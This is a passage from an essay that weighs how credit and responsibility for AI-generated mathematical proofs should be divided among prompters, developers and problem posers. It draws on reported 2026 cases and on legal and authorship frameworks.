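The model needed just under one hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The demand for eight hours therefore never took effect, although it may have discouraged the model from dismissing the task at the start.

Almost nobody treated the prompters as drivers, and it isn't clear who wrote or ran the prompt. KOCPC's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Solves 50-Year Graph Theory Problem* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher, Ethan Knight, announced the proof and released the prompt, but he may not have run the model. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* refers to "the prompters" without naming them. Two write-ups by mathematicians for their colleagues don't name them either. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) attributes the proof to GPT-5.6,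 and the title of *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) attributes it to the company.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. A forum commenter, mNovak, agreed that much of the text urges the model to solve the problem, but noticed that a lot of it also supplies strategies. This difference matters to whether the prompter was steering, because urging effort is like telling a taxi driver to hurry, while suggesting a strategy is like suggesting a road.

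The proof assumes that some bridgeless graph has no cycle double cover. This means that a certain system of equations, in which every unknown is 0 or 1, has no solution. Some of the equations must then add up to 0 = 1, and the proof derives a contradiction from that. The prompters would earn credit for the route only if they had pointed the model toward something like this argument. Specialists can compare both documents because OpenAI published them.

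One instruction did carry a risk. OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof existed, which kept it from spending effort searching for a counterexample. This was the right choice for the cycle double cover conjecture, but on the Jacobian conjecture it would have made the model look for a proof that does not exist.

We can't tell from a single success how much any of these instructions mattered. To find out, someone would have to run the same model many times with the full prompt and many times with only the conjecture, then compare how often it succeeded. First Proof provides weaker evidence of the same kind. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalls that the model solved two of the problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as its training continued. Staff were also suggesting strategies during that time, which may have helped, but Lee attributes the gain to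 training rather than better prompts.

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two cryptography papers that come closer to a natural experiment. Unclonable encryption uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to stop a thief from splitting an encrypted message into two versions that would both reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions, and the open question was whether an efficient scheme could be secure without them.

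Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. He set GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to work in two-hour stretches, checking its progress after each one and redirecting it when necessary. After several rounds he had a proof he believed and a rough draft, which he cleaned up and reorganized. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, used the same model in a UCLA harness that helps models propose and criticize solutions. Their paper says that the model produced the construction and the main proof ideas, and that they refined and verified the work and take responsibility for it. Ragavan's paper also credits the model with the core ideas.

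Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 one morning, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later. Neither paper was public when a mutual acquaintance noticed the overlap and put the researchers in touch. They have since discussed merging the papers.

Ragavan steered the model by hand, while Ananth and Sahai left much of the steering to a harness, yet all three reached the same result on the same day. Ananth and Sahai got there about three hours before Ragavan, and either side would have found it without the other. When people find the same thing independently, it usually suggests that the field was ready for the idea, and both get credit. But here both sides used the same model, which may explain the coincidence better than anything about how they worked.

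Still, all three prompters were experts in the field or training to be, and nobody knows how many less skilled people gave the model the same question and got nothing, or got a false proof they couldn't recognize as false. Expertise also changed one of the papers. Just before posting it, Ananth remembered seeing the model's construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent, a professor at the University of Ottawa, and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier in the year. Only the proof that it offered stronger security was new. If Ananth hadn't remembered, he and Sahai might have claimed too much credit for the model, and therefore for themselves.

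### Control over what?

In *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, Cohen Ganot (2025) bases both credit and liability on control, so her legal argument offers a way to compare these cases. She recalls that in 1986 the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson listed five possible authors for a computer's output: the user, the computer, the developer, the user and developer together, or nobody. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Accountability Case Study 1* (2025) gives a similar list of candidates for blame in Tempe, from Herzberg herself to Arizona officials.

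Cohen Ganot starts with copyright, which goes to whoever made the creative choices in a work and lets them control its use. Tort law, the civil law of compensation for harm, places duties on whoever can prevent the harm. She concludes that both depend on control, and that whoever has an author's rights should also bear an author's liability. Most scientific journals already link authorship to responsibility, refusing to list an AI system as an author on the ground that it cannot take responsibility. When researchers share control with an AI company, she argues, they should also share authorship and liability in the same proportions, case by case, which in some cases would make the company a co-author.

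Cohen Ganot's main example is a search for antibiotics against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium that kills more than 10,000 people a year in the United States. A team at MIT trained a model on about 39,000 compounds, each labeled with how well it worked against MRSA. They examined how the model made its predictions, then used it to screen 12 million compounds available to buy. Laboratory tests of the most promising ones led to a new class of antibiotic candidates. The team published the result in December 2023 under more than 20 names, without listing or thanking an AI company. Cohen Ganot objects that the researchers took on full liability for a model they did not fully control, and full authorship of predictions they could not have made without it.

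But by her own account, the MIT researchers trained the model. They also chose the target, examined the model's reasoning and tested its output in a laboratory. That gave them about as much control as scientists have over any instrument. They didn't know in advance which compounds the model would pick, but if that means they lacked control, then nobody controls an experiment whose outcome is uncertain. The argument fits Ragavan better, because he could question and redirect GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra but had no part in training it.

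"Control" also means different things in the two halves of her framework. For liability, it is often enough that a person could have *prevented* the outcome. Vasquez did not control Uber's software, but she could have braked. Credit requires that a person helped to *produce* the outcome. Ragavan could have prevented his proof by closing his laptop, but he deserves no credit for that power. Cohen Ganot acknowledges in a footnote that control raises hard questions about agency and intention, and leaves them to later research. Her framework can't assign credit for a discovery until someone answers at least the question of what the person has to control.

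There are three main candidates: the goal, the method, and the decision to publish. The cases so far divide them as follows.

| Result | Goal | Method | Decision to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA antibiotics | MIT team | Team trained the model; the model picked candidates | MIT team |
| Cycle double cover | OpenAI staff, from a known conjecture | Model, with some strategies from the prompt | OpenAI |
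| Unclonable encryption (Ragavan) | Ragavan, from a known question | Model, with Ragavan's redirection | Ragavan |
| Unclonable encryption (Ananth and Sahai) | Ananth and Sahai, from the same question | Model, inside a UCLA harness | Ananth and Sahai |
| Aaronson-Ambainis | Turturean, from a known conjecture | Model, inside Turturean's harness | Turturean and Physical Superintelligence |

In every case, people chose the goal and decided whether to publish. The main difference between the cases is who found the method, and discovery credit has traditionally gone to whoever found it. For example, someone who proves a famous conjecture gets credit for the proof even though the goal had been public for decades.

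A prompter who chooses the method, and not just the goal, is more like a driver than a passenger. The decision to publish has no good counterpart in a car. A self-driving car's mistake takes effect almost immediately, so a safety driver has only seconds to catch it, but a false proof harms nobody until someone releases it, and its prompter can spend a month checking it first. A prompter who publishes an error therefore has less excuse than a safety driver who misses one. The prompter is also less likely to be a moral crumple zone, meaning a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, unless an employer or a deadline has made proper checking impossible.

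Prompters' control over whether a result is published is a strong reason to hold them accountable for what they publish, but it does little to show that they made the discovery. A journal editor also controls whether a paper appears and can be blamed for publishing nonsense, but has not discovered the good results that the journal publishes.

### What the prompter can claim

The case for the prompter has to rest on some contribution other than the power to publish, such as choosing the problem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, a mathematician describes a theorem that was easy to prove and even to state. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. A prompter who does this and leaves the proof to a model has done the hard part, so it would be unfair to call them a passenger.

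The same can't be said for well-known open problems. Picking one still takes some judgment. Sutherland points out that a problem's reputation for being hard may reduce the attention it gets, so it can take some independence to try it at all. But Ananth says that when people hear an open problem, they now usually see whether GPT can solve it. Once everyone does that, choosing a known problem hardly distinguishes one prompter from another.

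Persistence used to be a good reason to give a mathematician credit, since it could mean years of work. In the cycle double cover prompt, OpenAI only had to ask for persistence in one sentence and supply the computing. Ragavan put in more effort, returning every two hours to check the work and redirect it, although he notes that the whole project took two weeks and a day from the first idea.

Exercising judgment during the run gives the prompter a better claim to credit. The essay *Research after AI* describes a researcher who brings the problem, rejects bad answers, recognizes a good one and writes it up responsibly, while the key idea comes from the model. The result depends partly on the researcher, since asking a different question or accepting a bad answer too early would have led somewhere else. Yet the essay leaves open whether this is enough for credit, because directing a search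 is not obviously the same as inventing what the search finds. It compares the researcher to Steve Jobs, whose admirers can confuse knowing what product to ask for with the engineering that made it work. It also separates responsibility for a result from the origin of its central idea, which journals tend to merge. The person who publishes a wrong proof is to blame for it, even if the central idea came from elsewhere.

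*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful defense of prompters, based on what universities already accept. In its example, Professor Smith gives a postdoc named Charlie the thesis of a paper, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticizes it, and Charlie revises it. Smith then checks the argument and the references and adds her name as senior author. Professor Jones does the same things, except that her Charlie is a language model.

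The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

1. A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to its data.
2. Drafting the work or reviewing it critically.
3. Approving the final version.
4. Agreeing to be accountable for it.

Smith meets all four without writing a word. Jones has made the same contributions, so she must be an author too. Hurshman and colleagues argue that anyone who rejects this conclusion would also have to deny authorship to many senior academics.

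They consider several objections. One is that a human Charlie would have learned from the work, so replacing him with a model removes a chance for mentorship. They accept that this may be a good reason to discourage the practice, but not a reason to deny that Jones is an author. Another is that models invent facts and citations. They answer that users who do not check the output fail the second condition and are not authors. Since a model cannot answer for its share of the work, Jones may have to vouch for the whole paper, while Smith can trust Charlie with some of it. In that respect Jones may be more of an author than Smith. Critics might also say that communication requires an intention, which a language model lacks. The reply is that Jones supplies the intention when she endorses the text as what she wants to say.

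This argument works well for authorship, but it supports less about who made a discovery. Smith and Jones both start with a thesis and the outline of an argument. The equivalent in mathematics is a statement to prove and a plan for proving it, which the University of Washington researchers supply when they sketch a proof. Someone who pastes in a famous conjecture supplies no new statement and may have no plan. Smith also shares the credit. Charlie would be first author, and if the key idea was his, colleagues would expect her to say so. Jones is the sole author because her assistant cannot be listed as one, and Hurshman and colleagues find it rather unfair that she gets more credit than Smith for the same work. At most, then, the analogy supports giving a careful prompter a senior author's share of the credit, but not the postdoc's share as well.

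Checking a proof matters less to the prompter's claim to credit when a proof assistant can do it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagines that Person A gets a model to solve an important problem with one prompt, and that software confirms the proof. Person B then works through the solution and explains it so other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks people will want B to get most of the credit, in the form of the gratitude they feel toward the writer of a beautiful textbook. Twice, younger collaborators of his have done something like what A does, giving GPT-5.6 Pro a problem he liked and had thought hard about and getting a solution in one attempt.

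### Prompting a question or buying a paper

Giovanni Mongardi argued in 2026 that some prompting is uncomfortably close to buying from a paper mill, a business that sells finished research papers to people who want publications. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted his comment from Proofs and Prompts, a public forum about AI and mathematics, on the social network Mathstodon. Everyone condemns people who buy a finished paper, even if they then rewrite it and learn what it contains, but some accept people who give a known question to a language model, then understand the answer and write it down. Mongardi holds that nobody could tell these two apart, and that in a world where AI proves results "it is not possible to claim authorship" of any of them.

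Ananth, Sahai and Ragavan all named the model, whereas someone who buys a paper lies about where it came from. Naming the model avoids that dishonesty but doesn't establish a claim to the discovery. If a buyer printed "I purchased this proof" on the first page, readers might forgive the purchase, but they wouldn't credit the buyer with the discovery.

Checking the results isn't enough to earn a prompter credit either. Mongardi's buyer, who has learned the paper's content and may have rewritten it, could also review it critically, approve it and accept accountability for it. That would meet the last three of the medical editors' conditions but not the first, which is contributing to the work itself. A prompter who relays a known question doesn't meet the first condition either, unless choosing the question is enough, and a buyer can also choose which paper to order.

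One remaining difference is that a purchased paper has a human author who loses the recognition for it, whereas a model, as *Research after AI* points out, has no career to damage. The prompter has not taken credit from the model but may still be claiming too much, and this can hurt other people. For example, a job candidate who spent years proving a theorem may be competing with someone who got an equally important one from an afternoon with a model.

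The computer scientist Lance Fortnow is more generous to the prompter in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). If an outside researcher uses a released model to settle an open question, even with a single prompt, Fortnow treats the model as a tool. The researcher should disclose the model's role and can be the author. But Fortnow also imagines working by email with a student and later learning that the student was giving his messages to ChatGPT and sending back its answers. He would remove the student from the paper, though he would find it strange to list himself as the only author.

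In Fortnow's examples, a researcher and a student both pass text to a machine, but only the researcher remains an author. The researcher at least decided what to ask, while the student relayed someone else's questions and concealed it. This suggests that Fortnow gives real weight to setting the goal. But setting the goal can now be automated too. A commenter on his post says that an AI wrote the prompt behind OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. The commenter supposes, half seriously, that the author must be whoever prompted the AI to write that prompt.

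Mongardi's objection is strongest against the passenger, who asked a known question and took the answer. It is much weaker against someone who supplied the outline of the argument, or who noticed that the third approach was failing and saw why. He is right that a reader cannot tell from the finished paper which of these the prompter did, but other evidence can exist. In Tempe, investigators could check Vasquez's account against the car's data. A saved transcript of the prompts and replies would let readers check a prompter's account in the same way, so prompters who want credit for steering have a good reason to publish one.

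## When does the credit belong to the developers?

Ragavan and Turturean each used a model that another company had trained. When prompters work for the company that trained the model, the colleagues who built it have a rival claim to the credit, because building it may have taken far more work and skill than asking it a question. A public disagreement about this began in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

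### One name on the paper

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős showed that a large grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Its proof gave no value for δ, but *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) showed that 0.014 works.

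The points of Erdős's grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with richer number systems that contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Two points are exactly one unit apart when their difference is one of these numbers. This gives a grid in many dimensions, which the model projected onto the plane. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and seven other outside mathematicians, traces many of the ingredients to earlier work. One new step was to let the number systems grow more complex without limit instead of fixing one.

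People seem to have done little between the question and the answer, so whoever ran the model was close to being a passenger in a self-driving car. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the team asked the model whether Erdős was right. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built scaffolding for it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. The model generated the mathematics in one shot, as Alon and colleagues put it, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

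Four days after the announcement, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch discussed the result in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). He noted that OpenAI had listed itself as the only author, and that its employee Lijie Chen had used the model and two others, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, had verified the proof. When a reader complained about the author line, Gasarch suggested that perhaps these three should have been authors.

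Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, disagreed with Gasarch. He said the achievement belonged to the whole company, because a lot goes into creating a model that can produce such a result, and that it was inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel." Gasarch deferred to him because Bubeck works on AI at OpenAI, though that also gives Bubeck an interest in the answer.

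Other readers suspected that staff had adjusted the system after failed attempts, and that OpenAI had left out their names to make the model look more independent. They offered no evidence, and one commenter answered that the paper describes the process as completely automated. But outsiders couldn't check, because OpenAI had shown them only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, Bubeck has a good argument against crediting Chen alone. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. Tests like this help separate the prompter's contribution from the developer's, because if a model usually succeeds when given only the question, it hardly matters who typed it.

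Experts have credited the result differently. Alon and colleagues, who include Will Sawin, attribute it to an internal model at OpenAI, while Sawin's own paper attributes it to "a team at OpenAI." The company's name on the author line can refer to either the model or the team.

### Three thousand physicists

Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, agreed with Bubeck about this paper. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, he compared the paper to the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists found at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The author line of *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model* (2012) lists only "The ATLAS Collaboration," the group that built and ran one of the collider's detectors, and nearly three thousand names appear at the end. The collaboration also dedicated the paper to colleagues who had died before they could see the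 full significance of their contributions.

Fortnow thinks that if OpenAI formally published its paper, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to deal with legal matters. This would recognize the whole company's work, as Bubeck wanted, without leaving individuals anonymous. Engineers who left OpenAI could then show that they took part in the discovery, as ATLAS physicists can when they move to another university. They can't show this with an author line that contains only the company's name.

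It is less clear whether every engineer at OpenAI belongs on such a list. The ATLAS physicists were looking for the Higgs boson, while many people who worked on OpenAI's general-purpose model had presumably never thought about the unit distance problem. These people may be more like the staff who ran the collider, which also served a rival experiment, CMS. The ATLAS collaboration thanked those staff but did not make them authors for that work. But OpenAI's model supplied a complete proof, while the collider only supplied particle collisions that the physicists still had to record and analyze.

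Some publishers would not accept a company as an author in any case. The mathematician Michael Harris quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. The association, which publishes many of the leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human being and does not currently permit collective authorship. It would therefore reject papers by "OpenAI" or "The ATLAS Collaboration" unless they named individual people as authors.

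A company that owns a result can also decide which outsiders may become authors. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system." Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

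*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarizes Buckmaster's account. In that account, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to have him author a paper about its result, but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster suspected that news of their progress had prompted OpenAI's effort. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof.

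If Bubeck is right, neither man had contributed to OpenAI's proof, and Buckmaster could have earned authorship only by explaining it. If Bubeck is wrong, Alpöge presumably had a claim similar to Buckmaster's. Neither case justifies treating the two differently. Working for a rival doesn't change what someone contributed, so it is a poor basis for deciding authorship.

The large effort needed to train a model does not settle whether the company that built it should be named first. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Alpöge working with Claude, even though Anthropic's engineers had built Claude, just as OpenAI's had built the model behind the unit distance result. Alpöge is credited despite having written that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

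### Before and after release

Fortnow treats a released model as a tool, but while a model is still internal, he considers its developers authors when it proves a result. In either case, he would not list as authors the mathematicians whose papers were in the training data, because researchers cite the work they rely on instead of adding its authors to their own papers.

This rule avoids an awkward consequence of Bubeck's argument. Building GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also took a large effort at OpenAI. If effort were enough for authorship, OpenAI would be a co-author of both papers on unclonable encryption and of every other theorem anyone proves with the model.

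But a model is just as capable the day before its release as the day after. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a large batch of results from an internal model and announced that the company was working to release the model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Under Fortnow's rule, authorship of these results goes to OpenAI's staff, but a mathematician who waits for the release and spends three hours on a similar problem can be the sole author of the solution.

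The difference makes more sense when we consider who runs the model. Before release, the developer's employees usually choose the problems, run the model and decide what to publish, so the developer is also the prompter. After release, other people do these things. Fortnow's rule works for the unit distance paper because OpenAI was both developer and prompter, but someone other than the developer can prompt a model even when it is not public.

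In the Aaronson-Ambainis case, Turturean used an unreleased Anthropic model. Read literally, a rule that credits developers for discoveries made with their unreleased models would count Anthropic's staff as the proof's authors. But Turturean prompted the model and answers for the paper, which are good reasons to treat him like the user of a released model. Someone at Anthropic decided to give him access that most mathematicians lacked, and that decision may have determined who got to the proof first. Turturean should disclose that advantage, but giving a customer early access does not make Anthropic a co-author.

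Fortnow doesn't discuss companies that build only a harness. If the same rule applied, people who built a private harness would be authors until they released it. This changes little in Turturean's case, because he built the harness himself. But suppose a colleague had built it for general use and Turturean had only given it the conjecture. The colleague would have a strong claim to credit if the harness had supplied a new way of combining partial arguments that the proof needed, and a much weaker one if it had only restarted the model whenever it stopped. A rule based on whether the harness was public wouldn't distinguish these cases.

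Fortnow's example of the student who secretly relays ChatGPT's answers shows another limit of the rule. OpenAI does not become an author, because ChatGPT is a released product. The rule also excludes the student, which leaves Fortnow as the only author of a paper to which, by his own description, he contributed about half. The rule can be used to decide who signs the paper, but not to credit Fortnow with the ideas that came from ChatGPT.

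Suppose the student works at OpenAI and uses an internal model instead. The emails could be identical word for word, but under the rule the people who built the model would become Fortnow's co-authors without his knowing it.

Fortnow imagines an extreme case, an AI mathematician that reads papers and occasionally writes one of its own without being prompted. He would make its builder the author, which is reasonable because nobody else chose anything. But if a university bought this machine and left it running, the release rule would deny the builder authorship even though there would be no prompter to credit instead. Developers have their best claim to credit when users contribute least, and releasing a model does not guarantee that its users will contribute more.

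### "All responsibility and no credit"

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of a model called Astra, on subjects ranging from error-correcting codes to the packing of balls in high-dimensional space. OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. In May, Bubeck had emphasized the effort of the whole company, but OpenAI now attributed the mathematical arguments to its system. Employees had helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI added that claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI system had generated entirely would misrepresent how the result came about.

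This angered some supporters of the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics that affirms "the humanity of authorship." In Silicon Reckoner, Harris quoted a private message from one of the declaration's authors, who called it clever and "extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to claim all the responsibility and none of the credit.

OpenAI's position, though modest, is open to criticism because it separates credit for a paper from responsibility for it. Readers usually expect the person they praise for a paper to answer for it too. OpenAI also still benefits when the credit goes to Astra, because it sells access to its models. In a comment on Silicon Reckoner, Harris guessed at a further motive. He suspects that OpenAI hopes one of its models will someday win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and does not want the award to go to its engineers.

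Taking responsibility for correctness was also fairly safe, because Astra had produced a Lean proof of each result. The complaints that followed were about attribution, which Lean does not check. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016. The company replied that it was responsible for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

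Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, told the magazine that OpenAI should have to meet the same academic standards as everyone else. A mathematician facing Miller's accusation might have to answer to a university or a journal. It is less clear who could require the same of OpenAI, or which of its employees would have to respond.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes what sounds like the opposite complaint, that AI companies produce proofs in a way that "seems designed to excuse humans from responsibility for scientific work." The original proof had 17 million lines of Lean code, and the association argued that nobody could reasonably claim to be responsible for it or even to understand it.

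McBurnett reports that Lean's community certified the proof within a day, and that a team at Anthropic soon rewrote it in about 300,000 lines with a reading guide. People could therefore vouch that the theorem was true before they understood why. Still, the two complaints are compatible, because a company can accept responsibility in a statement while no particular person in it does. That would leave a responsibility gap if something went wrong.

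A reader of Harris's post proposed that whoever takes the credit for the good points of a publication should also take the blame for the bad ones. By that rule, an AI company that wants credit for the good its software does should accept liability for the harm. The reader wondered whether the companies would agree.

OpenAI would risk little by agreeing for ten theorems, since a wrong theorem seldom injures anyone. A developer that claimed credit for everything its customers achieved would risk much more, because by the same rule it would also be liable for their faulty code and bad medical advice. Under Fortnow's rule, the developer gets neither the credit nor the liability after release, because the user is the author and answers for the paper. A developer can't fairly claim a customer's proof as its own achievement while holding the customer solely responsible for mistakes. Electrek made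 a similar complaint about Tesla's driving software.

### The carmaker and the train

Britain's new statute will make a company responsible for how its authorized cars drive themselves. One could argue that developers should likewise get the credit for what their AI discovers. The people who prompted the AI didn't choose the number systems in the unit distance proof, just as passengers in a self-driving car don't decide when it brakes. If a driverless taxi got through a snowstorm safely, people would sooner praise its engineers than its passenger.

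But the British rules do not depend on whether the company deserves blame. It makes sense to give the company the duty even if nobody there was careless, because the company, unlike a passenger, can correct a software fault, and can do so in every car that runs the software. Crediting OpenAI with a proof does not correct anything. It might encourage OpenAI to build better models, but the company already has commercial reasons to do that.

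French law offers a closer parallel, because it requires proof that the manufacturer was at fault. For credit, the equivalent of fault would be something specific that the developer did well in building the model, such as devising a new training method that let it sustain a long argument. The people who devised that method would deserve praise for it, and some praise for the theorems it made possible. This claim is narrower than Bubeck's, because it requires evidence about what mattered to the discovery and credits particular people instead of the whole company.

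Release also affects AI developers and car companies differently. Under Fortnow's rule, credit moves away from the developer when outsiders start using its model, whereas in Britain the company will become more responsible once the government authorizes its car and the person inside can stop watching the road. Most AI companies tell users to check what their models write, which makes a released model more like a Level 2 car than a self-driving one. If a developer guaranteed its model's proofs so that users no longer had to check them, it would have a duty like the carmaker's. That wouldn't show that the developer had discovered the proofs, because a company can guarantee a proof that someone else found.

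Bubeck's funnel argument also applies to blame, which is uncomfortable for developers. In Tempe, Vasquez was the last person in a long process, and prosecutors charged only her. If it is wrong to single out the last person for praise, it is hard to see why it would be right to single them out for blame, at least where others contributed as much to the outcome.

In a comment on Silicon Reckoner, Harris argued against crediting the machine by comparing it to a train he had taken from New York to Philadelphia. He observed that nobody thought he should have paid his fare to the train itself, although it had done most of the work. He also looked for cases in which people are responsible for something they did not intend. He supposed that a court would have made him pay the dry cleaning bill if he had vomited on his neighbor, but he could think of no unintentional act that had earned anyone credit.

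The train example is also an argument against crediting developers. The passenger owes the railroad nothing beyond the fare. If Harris had given a lecture in Philadelphia, the railroad would not have shared the credit for it. This fits Fortnow's view that users of a released model pay a subscription and keep the credit for what they do with it.

But a train takes passengers to a station that the railroad company already knows about. A model that proves an open conjecture produces a result that nobody knew, including the company that built it. If a train left its tracks and reached an undiscovered city, a passenger's ticket would prove only that the passenger had been on board.

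## What is owed to the person who posed the problem, and to those whose earlier work was used?

Prompters and developers could argue over these proofs only because others had posed the questions and earlier mathematicians had published many of the ideas the models combined. In 2026 some of those mathematicians complained that AI companies had overlooked them. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had no such complaint, but his account of how a model answered one of his questions shows unusually clearly what a problem poser contributes.

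### Who did what on one open problem

Conitzer works on mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions, votes and other group decisions in which people may act selfishly. In 2015 he presented two open problems at the Simons Institute. The first is to determine how hard it is for a computer to find the best rules for a given situation, if the rules can't involve chance and any money some participants pay must go to the others. Conitzer had worked on both problems and kept offering them to other researchers without getting a solution, though he isn't sure how hard anyone tried.

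In 2026 researchers at Google asked him for open problems for a workshop, and he decided to post these two on his blog as well. Before posting them, he gave them to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, as he describes in AI fails' *More on AI and math*. The model couldn't open his PDF, so it guessed what the first problem was and spent a long time on a different one that he and his colleagues had solved years earlier. Once it had the right problem, it made about as much progress as he would have expected from a very competent doctoral student in a week, but it solved neither problem.

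His colleague Ryan O'Donnell then gave the first problem to the same model and got a solution on the first try, after nearly an hour. O'Donnell is a theoretical computer scientist but doesn't work on mechanism design. According to AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, he suggested that the model first try to prove the problem NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The other likely answer was that a fast method existed, and Conitzer had thought an AI finding one would make a nice story.

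O'Donnell made the suggestion because he felt the model was probably better at hardness proofs. His hint therefore came from knowing the model and required no special knowledge of the problem. It may have made the difference, but two people's attempts are too few to show that, especially since one attempt began with a PDF that wouldn't open.

The proof was more than seven pages long, and Conitzer had trouble following it even though it was in his own field. He and O'Donnell had the model look for mistakes, and it found none. Conitzer still wasn't satisfied, so he proved the result himself. His two-page proof establishes a slightly stronger result. He says it helped to know which way the problem would turn out.

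The model found the first proof, O'Donnell picked a direction and started the run, and Conitzer asked the question and supplied the proof that other researchers are more likely to read. Conitzer clearly deserves credit for his proof, but it's harder to say what he would have been owed if he had only asked the question.

### What a question earns

Mathematicians have usually named a problem after the person who posed it and given most of the other credit to the person who solved it. The Poincaré conjecture is still named after Henri Poincaré, who posed it in 1904, but the Clay Mathematics Institute offered its million-dollar prize to Grigori Perelman, who proved it. A solved problem can also lose the poser's name, as when Louis Mordell's conjecture of 1922 became Faltings's theorem after Gerd Faltings proved it in 1983. Paul Erdős even paid people who solved his problems, including $1,000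 to Endre Szemerédi.

Luck also affects whose name is attached to a result. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls announcing a result in a remark at the bottom of his last slide, shortly after leaving academia. He hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it, and that the "intrinsic randomness of attribution" might leave his name on the theorem. Most questions never get a name. Conitzer's problem, for example, is known by a description, computing the optimal deterministic budget-balanced mechanism.

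People who solve a problem sometimes offer co-authorship to the person who posed it. Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026) describes two hypothetical cases in which Alice makes a conjecture, does some work on it, and then turns down the solvers' offer of co-authorship. In one, the solvers are famous, and she thinks it's more impressive that they cared about her question than that she helped answer it. In the other, she doesn't really understand the final paper. The offers are courtesies, and Alice had done some work beyond asking the question, so these cases don't suggest that posing a problem earns authorship by itself.

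This division of rewards made sense when solving was the hard part. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that most of his colleagues have valued problem solving highly, while many saw theory building as a means to an end. Older problems carried more prestige, and solving a famous century-old one almost guaranteed publication in a top journal. But if AI can now produce solutions as easily as OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 suggest, finding a question worth answering may be the scarcer skill.

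One reason to give posers more credit is that when they publish a good question, they now risk having someone else solve it first. Mathematicians used to be able to share a promising problem and still have years to work on it. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it. He thinks this may discourage people from sharing research directions at all. He also argues that people are using up good open problems faster than they can replace them. Posers who expect no credit might keep their questions private and give them to a model themselves.

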